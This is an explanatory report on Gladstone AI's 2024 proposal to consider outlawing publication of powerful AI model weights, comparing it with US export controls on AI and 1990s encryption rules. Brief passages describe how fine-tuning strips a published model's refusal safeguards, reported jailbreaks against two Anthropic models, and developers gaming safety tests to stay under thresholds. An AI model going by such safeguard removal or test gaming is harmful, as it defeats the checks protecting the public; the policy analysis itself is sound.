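# Gladstone AI's 2024 Proposal to Outlaw Publishing Powerful AI Model Weights, and the Export-Control Analogy

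## What Gladstone AI proposed

In February 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person American company that briefs officials on artificial intelligence, gave the US State Department a plan for heading off catastrophic risks from AI. Among many other measures, Gladstone proposed that the government consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful AI models. At the time, US developers routinely posted such weights online for anyone to download. The proposal can be compared with export controls on goods that have both civilian and military uses, which Gladstone itself drew on, and with the 1990s restrictions on sending encryption software abroad.

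### Weights, open release and training compute

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs through trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text. For each one, a computer compares the model's prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines weights as the final mathematical parameters that encode an AI system's learned capabilities. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and can change its behavior by training it further, which engineers call fine-tuning.

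Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. They can then watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight" (Gladstone's term is "open-access"). The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that have released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

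Any rule aimed at "powerful" models needs a way to identify them, and the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP took ten times as many operations as one trained with 10²⁴. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but it appeals to regulators because developers can calculate it before training starts.

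### Who wrote the plan, and for whom

Edouard and Jeremie Harris, brothers who had previously run an AI start-up, began briefing US officials in 2021. Billy Perrigo, who obtained the plan before its release, reported this history in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024). Officials mostly agreed that the risks were serious but said another department was responsible. Late that year the brothers found interest in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

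The brothers wrote the plan with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who has since left Gladstone to start a political action committee on AI safety. They spoke to more than 200 people in government, at AI companies and elsewhere. In GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris described workshops at which government specialists in weapons of mass destruction attacked the team's analysis and recommendations.

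The report's first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. Egan reported for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that a department official confirmed the commission and stressed the same point. Nearly every headline accurately called the plan "government-commissioned", but the fact that the government paid for it doesn't show whether anyone in office agreed with it.

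### What the authors asked for

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, sorted their recommendations into five "lines of effort". For the first one to three years they wanted the executive branch to act alone, setting up an observatory to track advanced AI, interim safety rules for developers, and controls on the AI supply chain, including export controls. Meanwhile, the government would train officials, write contingency plans, and fund safety research and technical standards. From about the fourth year Congress would take over, creating a licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration and establishing civil and criminal liability. Treaties, an international agency to verify compliance, and joint supply-chain controls with allies would come last.

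In its full 247-page plan, Gladstone AI proposed that the authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences, with jail a possible penalty. TIME brought the proposal to wide attention. The plan's executive summary does not mention a ban and only lists open-access models as a part of the supply chain especially prone to proliferation. Most retellings make the proposal sound stronger than a call to "consider" a ban, but several other parts of the plan would restrict publication even if Congress never passed an explicit ban.

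The fullest public account of those parts is *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a section-by-section review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The interim rules would look much like the later licensing system. Gladstone AI named four existing laws that might let the president impose the rules, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, but conceded that these laws might not be enough. The fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz thought was unlikely to work.

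Under the permanent regime, a developer using more than a certain amount of compute would need a licence to train and deploy a model. Civil liability would add a duty of care, including a duty to safeguard the weights of advanced models. Publishing weights would be hard to reconcile with that duty, and Mowshowitz read the liability section as amounting to a ban on open weights in its own right. Developers could volunteer for the stricter licensing tier in exchange for protection from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). The criminal provisions would cover conduct such as defying an order to stop. Emergency powers would let the agency suspend licences and, in extreme cases, impose a general moratorium, though companies could later sue for losses if the order proved unjustified.

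### The example tiers

Gladstone AI based its example regime on a "breakout timeline", a concept familiar from nuclear arms control. Here it means the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. The regime aims for 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Spread over 18 months, or some 47 million seconds, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The rules would therefore have to keep unlicensed actors below that sustained rate, and lower still to allow for better algorithms. Weights matter so much in the scheme because publishing those of a GPT-4-class model would reduce everyone else's breakout time to the time needed to download them.

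According to Mowshowitz, Tier 2 starts at 10²³ FLOP, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 model also moves to Tier 3 if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Gladstone AI described a leak of Tier 3 weights as an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk, and considered Tier 4 models too dangerous to develop for now. Mowshowitz inferred that open release would be acceptable in Tier 1 and forbidden in Tier 3, with the cutoff somewhere in Tier 2.

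Edouard Harris posted a correction in the comments under the review. He wrote that all the numbers illustrated how to calculate consistent thresholds and were not recommendations, because the field moves too fast for a fixed figure to stay current during the months officials take to digest a long report. Mowshowitz accepted this but thought readers would treat the figures as a proposal anyway, so authors would do better to choose examples they would defend.

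Published accounts of the example numbers differ slightly on where GPT-4 falls. TIME described the example ban on training as starting just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which would leave both models legal. Mowshowitz, using an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, put GPT-4 inside Tier 4. Harris endorsed TIME's wording in his comment, but he called the limit the Tier 3 threshold and did not say which side of it GPT-4 falls on. The accounts differ by only a factor of two. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, and CSIS places it only at the 10²⁵ level, so TIME and Mowshowitz may have relied on different guesses.

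The tiers' practical effect is easier to see with models whose makers published the figures. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* pointed out at the time that a ban would hit Meta, which was about to release Llama 3. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. The following figures are based on Meta's published parameter counts, token counts and MMLU scores for three of its open-weight models, before any tuning for chat.

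| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Example tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.5% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2% | 4 |

Llama 2 70B, already public when Gladstone delivered the plan, is in Tier 2, about one percentage point below the MMLU threshold for Tier 3. Llama 3 70B is in Tier 3 on both tests, so Meta could not have released it. Llama 3.1 405B is well into Tier 4, so Meta could not lawfully have trained it. On MMLU alone it would have reached only Tier 3, because no MMLU score puts a model in Tier 4.

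The compute and MMLU tests can also disagree about small models trained on a great deal of text. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and puts it in Tier 2. Meta reported that the chat version scored 69.4% on MMLU when given five worked examples first, and 73.0% when allowed to reason step by step. Meta may be free to publish the weights under the first method, but the model would be controlled under the second. A regulator would have to specify the testing procedure in some detail and account for developers who prefer a low score. Gladstone AI itself warned, as The Decoder noted, that developers can easily manipulate safety tests.

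### The authors' case for restricting weights

Edouard Harris said he did not enjoy making this recommendation. He told TIME that open source is "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid measures like this. He and his brother expected the proposal to be unpopular.

Gladstone AI proposed the ban because anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards. A company may train its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but the refusal depends on the weights, and further training can undo it. Release is also permanent. If someone fine-tunes a published model for an attack, Edouard Harris told VentureBeat, "you can't take it back". Gladstone adds that a model's good safety record while closed is weak evidence that it will be safe once open, because strangers can then modify it in ways its developer never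 tested. It also argues that controls on distribution or use do not work after release, so the law can act only before the weights are published.

All of this is true of every open-weight model, including weak ones that nobody would think of banning, so the case for a ban also depends on how the balance shifts as models become more capable. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that people learn useful things about safety by experimenting with open models, but that as models grow more powerful, the risks of open access come to outweigh the benefits. That is a forecast, and there was little evidence for it in 2024. According to Egan, one employee of a well-known AI lab had told the team that open release of a particular next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". An anonymous opinion about an unnamed model is weak support for creating a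 criminal offence. Harris also conceded that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous a determined person could make an open model. He took this as a reason for early controls, so that open releases could continue safely later, which suggests he had in mind conditional limits rather than a permanent ban. The same uncertainty is equally a reason to doubt that anyone could have set those limits at the right level.

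### Where to draw the line

Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone AI's fears, liked the proposal's structure and thought some tier system was the only sane approach, but he found the example thresholds far too low. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, sits a little under halfway through Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale. Mowshowitz wrote that a leak of its weights would not be a big deal and within a year would hardly matter. He thought Tier 4 was worse because it included models that companies were already selling, and he saw no politically viable way to go backwards. He expected the thresholds as written to gravely harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as the United Kingdom.

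His own figures are 10 to 1,000 times higher. He would start Tier 2 at 10²⁴ and require developers to protect and withhold weights starting no lower than 10²⁵, and more probably at 10²⁶, then the level at which President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report to the government. He would not outlaw training below 10²⁷. With the threshold for weights at 10²⁶, Meta could have published the weights of all three Llama models in the table.

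Mowshowitz had argued that there was no practical way to stop GPT-4-level models from becoming generally available for long. Four months later, Meta supported his view by releasing Llama 3.1 405B, which had more estimated training compute than GPT-4. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz rated it below the best closed models of the day, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The example regime would therefore have outlawed the training of a model that was behind the frontier five months after the plan was finished.

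Raising the compute thresholds would not fix another weakness, which Gladstone AI acknowledged. Algorithms improve, so each year developers can get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. GPT-4's level, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below the Tier 4 threshold after about 13 months and below the Tier 3 threshold after less than four and a half years, at which point a developer could reach it in Tier 2. The thresholds would stay the same while the models allowed under them became more capable. A compute cap also gives developers a strong motive to improve algorithms faster, because efficiency becomes the only legal way to compete.

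Unlike a compute threshold, an MMLU score threshold does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but only models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP would have to take the test. Once a developer can reach 70% with less compute than that, the model would stay in Tier 1 and no one would have to check its score.

Gladstone AI proposed adjustable thresholds. The agency could raise the limit on training as evidence of safety came in, or lower it if existing models showed dangerous abilities. As algorithms became more efficient, the agency would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring smaller companies and university groups under the rules but could not recall weights that were already public. Gladstone AI conceded, in a passage that TIME quotes, that it could "ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. It suggested that the agency explore blocking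 the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, which would extend the controls from model files to scientific papers. Mowshowitz lists the kinds of research it had in mind, including FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up a core calculation in language models. Gladstone AI acknowledged that blocking such research might harm the American AI industry and might prove unworkable.

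## Export controls on dual-use goods and their use on AI models

Most of Gladstone AI's plan required Congress to pass new laws, but export controls already existed. The Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad, and since October 2022 it has used that power to keep advanced AI chips from China. Gladstone AI wanted similar controls on more of the AI supply chain, followed by international agreements like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

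### How the licensing system works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The department's rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which exporters work through in steps.

The exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character classification number. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. A D instead of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, the legal term for know-how. Entries set measurable limits. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the system, gives the main limit for AI chips as a "total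 processing performance" of 4,800. This score is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, just high enough to be controlled.

The exporter next checks the destination. A chip that needs a licence for China may need none for Canada, and most items that are not on the list can go almost anywhere without one. The exporter must then consider the buyer and the intended use. Commerce keeps a separate list of foreign organisations to which exporters cannot send even ordinary goods without a licence, and it requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows will go into a weapon of mass destruction. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a standing exception. For the others, the exporter applies for a licence,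 and officials start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption.

An export can also take place inside the United States. Section 734.13 of the EAR treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled plans to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen on a work visa, the company has exported the plans to Iran. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

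### The exclusion for published material

Publication exempts most material from the EAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal that will make it public.

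According to an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the EAR did not cover technology that became public through the transaction in question. A researcher could therefore send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence, even on a subject that was on the control list. Without this exclusion, a company uploading a previously unpublished file might appear to be exporting a controlled item.

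The current text has two exceptions. One is for certain encryption software, a remnant of the 1990s dispute. The other is for files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception is probably the nearest thing in the EAR to a control on publishing weights, since in both cases a machine can turn the file into something dangerous with little human effort. It also shows that Commerce can narrow the exclusion by regulation. But it covers one kind of product with one obvious use, while a language model's weights have many uses.

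A ban on publishing weights would go well beyond ordinary export law. Export controls limit what foreigners may receive, but an American company can generally give a controlled design to another American company. A ban would stop Americans from sharing a file openly with each other. It would also apply to publication, which normally ends the government's authority under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The prison sentence Gladstone AI proposes is less novel, because people who willfully violate export controls already face up to 20 years.

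### How far the nonproliferation analogy holds

Gladstone AI compared the arrival of advanced AI with that of nuclear weapons, and several parts of its plan have counterparts in the nuclear system. Its proposed supply-chain regime with allies resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Gladstone AI's proposed international agency would check that countries keep their promises on AI, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Export controls need this kind of cooperation because a buyer whom one country refuses can otherwise turn to another.

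The analogy is strongest for production. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, which few organisations can afford. Enriching uranium is also expensive, hard to hide and dependent on specialised equipment. In both cases, the consequences of a failure are hard to reverse. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model could have permanent access to everything the model can do.

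The analogy starts to fail because weights can be copied. A country that smuggles in ten centrifuges still needs many more for a weapons program, but someone who smuggles out one set of weights can make any number of copies at almost no cost, and no inspector can count them. Controls on weights therefore have to work every time, while controls on centrifuges are useful even if some get through. The bureau took this as a reason to scrutinise every application, but it is also a reason to expect the controls to fail eventually.

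Restricting model weights would also disrupt more civilian use than restricting enriched uranium, which has few legitimate buyers, mostly power companies and research reactors. Open-weight models have users in almost every kind of business. A unilateral American ban would not affect the weights that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have already published. China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, but no comparable agreement covers model weights.

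Nearly all of these objections are weaker for chips, which come from a handful of factories and cannot be copied the way files can. The nuclear precedent supports Gladstone AI's proposals on chips reasonably well, but it gives much less support to its proposal on publication.

### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024, three months after Gladstone AI delivered its plan, Representative Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) with bipartisan sponsors. The bill would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and to require Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners develop them. An older emergency-powers law made open-weight models harder to control because it protects trade in informational materials, and the bill would also have removed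 that obstacle.

Although the bill did not ban publication, a licence requirement for open-weight models could have had nearly the same effect, because anyone abroad can download a file from a public website. McCaul's committee approved the bill by a large majority that month, but the full House never voted on it and it lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025. By then Commerce had decided that the 2018 Act already gave it enough authority to control some weights.

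### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which added model weights to the control list for the first time, under a new entry, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold was 100 times the Tier 3 minimum in Gladstone AI's example and ten times the Tier 4 minimum.

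Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with a presumption of denial for most of the world. However, companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. To cover foreign developers, Commerce also applied the rule to weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could still send questions to a model whose weights were in Virginia.

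The rule exempted published weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why in the preamble. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups used open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. The bureau promised to keep watching for new risks.

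Officials had accepted much of the reasoning behind Gladstone AI's proposal. They agreed that access to weights makes safeguards easier to remove and that a leak is close to irreversible. They disagreed with Gladstone about whether the danger had arrived, and the evidence could support a different answer for a later model.

Under a second exemption, closed weights needed no licence if the model was less powerful than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone could download. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be over the threshold in 4E091 but still exempt. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised the level at which the Diffusion rule's controls began, whereas Gladstone AI expected the agency it proposed to lower its limits as algorithms improved.

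Companies could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without bringing it under the controls, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The second limit is higher once matching that model takes more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Under these provisions, an American developer with a closed frontier model would probably have been unable to get a licence to send the weights to an Indian company. Yet the developer could have posted the same weights on a public website without a licence, and anyone in India or China could then have downloaded them. The rule made sense as protection against the theft and diversion of secrets that companies wanted to keep, but it could contain dangerous capabilities only if developers chose not to publish.

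The licence requirements never took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client note from an American law firm, reports that Commerce also told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The rule's text, including 4E091, remained in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts treat the May announcement as the rescission.

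### The June 2026 directive

The same administration was the first to use export controls to cut off a frontier model, though nobody had proposed publishing that model's weights. In the second week of June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a limited version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because it feared that others would use it for hacking. On June 12, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States.

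Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as overseas customers. The lawyer Khawam (2026) explained in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for every customer in the world, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

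Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what led to the export controls. Anthropic said that the government was worried about reported "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It called the weaknesses minor and said that other companies' models shared them. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, for Fox Business, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic for handling the vulnerabilities recklessly and losing the government's trust. The official was anonymous and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, so neither account settles how serious the weaknesses were.

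The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the decision that day and promised to start restoring access the next day, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

### Doubts about the directive's legality

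Commerce did not publish the order or explain its legal basis when it acted. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security, concluded that the most likely authority was the 2018 Act. The Act lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers. But Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. If the 2018 Act was the authority, Commerce would have had to connect all those people's ordinary use of a chatbot with weapons of mass destruction.

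It is also unclear whether using a hosted model is an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only the model's answers. The deemed-export rule covers the release of controlled technology or source code. That might apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but it does not obviously apply to a customer who only uses the model. The Diffusion rule, still formally on the books that June, did not restrict online access and waived the deemed-export requirement for people employed by American companies.

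Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Just Security reported that speculation without endorsing it, and argued that Commerce could end it by explaining what the threat was and whether other companies' models posed it too. No court is known to have ruled on the directive, and lifting the controls removed the most pressing reason to sue.

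The directive is weak precedent for outlawing publication because it restricted access to two closed models and did not concern the release of weights. If Anthropic had already published Fable 5's weights, the publication exclusion would have taken them outside the EAR, and there would also have been no central service to switch off. The shutdown was quick only because the company controlled its own servers. The episode does support a narrower point in Gladstone AI's favor, that a government can act quickly against a closed model but has no equivalent remedy for an open one.

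### Rules since June 2026

Later measures have also not restricted published weights. After the directive, the White House introduced a voluntary framework for testing new models' hacking abilities before release. Tech Brew reported that it covers only state-of-the-art closed models, and one critic called the omission of open-weight models "baffling". A likely reason is that officials can learn little from a pre-release review of a model whose safeguards anyone can later remove.

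On November 19, 2026, Commerce finally removed most of the Diffusion rule from the regulations, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. The new rule focuses on computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will rent significant capacity to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 A100 chips.

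The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a loophole, since Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not buy. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, including open-weight ones. It does not affect weights that are already public, and American developers still need no export licence to publish new models.

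## The comparison with 1990s encryption export rules

Gladstone AI compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons, but opponents of controls on weights more often compare it with encryption software, whose export the US government tried to restrict for most of the 1990s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made the encryption comparison six years before Gladstone AI delivered its plan. The 2018 report noted that AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. It suggested that governments might try similar controls on AI, and treated the encryption rules as an example of poor regulation to avoid.

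Others have since made the case more directly. On the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington civil-liberties group, called the two disputes "very similar". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges".

### How the encryption rules worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department kept strong encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so anyone sending it abroad needed an arms-export licence. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications and worried that encryption would hide the messages of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug traffickers.

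In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not restrict printed code, so PGP's supporters published the program as books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages and rebuilt a newer version of PGP without breaking American law.

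Software companies could not take such risks. From 1992 the government quickly approved products with keys of 40 bits or fewer, so Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most of the world a version with 40-bit keys. Engineers called the weaker encryption "export-grade".

In late 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Clinton wrote in the order that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey. The move changed the agency in charge more than the rules. According to the federal appeals court decision *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999), Commerce denied encryption several exemptions that other software had, including those for publicly available programs and for programs that foreigners could already get elsewhere.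 Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could open counted as an export.

The 1990s encryption export rules are probably the closest American precedent for a ban on publishing weights. The government singled out encryption software and required a licence to publish it online. By contrast, the 2025 AI Diffusion rule controlled closed weights and exempted published ones.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of these controls. Anyone could publish encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they emailed the government a copy or the web address. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) reports that the European Union abolished its internal controls on cryptography the same year, and that the Clinton administration then relaxed its own rules for exports to EU members and some other Western countries.

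Today the Export Administration Regulations don't cover published encryption source code or finished programs whose source code is public. Since 2021 developers have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Closed commercial products with keys longer than 56 bits are still on the control list, though companies can export most of them under a standing exception.

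### Key length and training compute

The encryption rules, like most proposals for controlling AI models, depended on a number, in this case the length of the key in bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, or about 3 × 10²⁶ times. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user.

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit encryption key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, and volunteers who pooled their computers that year took about five months to break one. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Six months later the same machine, working with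 a network of volunteers, broke another in just over 22 hours.

EFF's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in nine days, but trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, still chose 56 bits as the general limit above which encryption needed controlling. That limit was already out of date as a measure of strong encryption when they agreed on it.

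Limits on training compute also become outdated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ four years later, after six halvings.

As technology improves, however, a key-length limit becomes too strict, while a compute limit becomes too loose. Faster computers made 40-bit products easier for intelligence agencies to read, so the government had no security reason to change the limit. Users and software companies suffered, and they pressed for a higher one. A compute limit has to be lowered, which is much harder because each reduction restricts people who were previously free to publish. Compute is also a cruder measure than key length. The key length of a well-designed cipher gives the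 number of keys an attacker must try, whereas two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in what they can do.

Export-grade encryption still made websites vulnerable 15 years after the rules changed. Web servers had supported the weak settings so that they could communicate with foreign browsers, and many operators never turned them off. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone sitting between a browser and a server made them use an export-grade key. These were 512-bit RSA keys, which are much weaker than their length suggests because they can be broken by factoring a large number. The researchers could break one in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Logjam, a similar attack announced two months later, targeted another method of agreeing keys and affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. The attacks exposed Americans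 as well as the foreigners for whom the government had intended the weak encryption.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three programmers challenged the rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed at the back. Officials said yes, because the book was in the public domain. He then asked about a floppy disk containing code from the book. After an internal appeal, the U.S. State Department (1995) told him that the disk was a defence article.

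Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey opened his opinion by complaining that the case was a classic example of people needlessly going to court. He assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what a computer could do with the disk. An appeals court sent the case back to the district court in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules.

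Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, an academic paper about it, or even instructions in English, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. He wrote Snuffle partly to protest the rules, which covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output. Bernstein showed that a little code could turn a freely available hash function into an encryption program, which made the distinction look absurd.

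In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that source code is speech because programmers write it for other people to read, and cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The majority replied that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a practical use.

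They then found that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a government restriction that applies before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and had no more specific criteria to follow. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

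Less than five months after that victory, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999), but that panel never ruled. Other courts have cited the opinion's reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the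 new export rules of January 2000.

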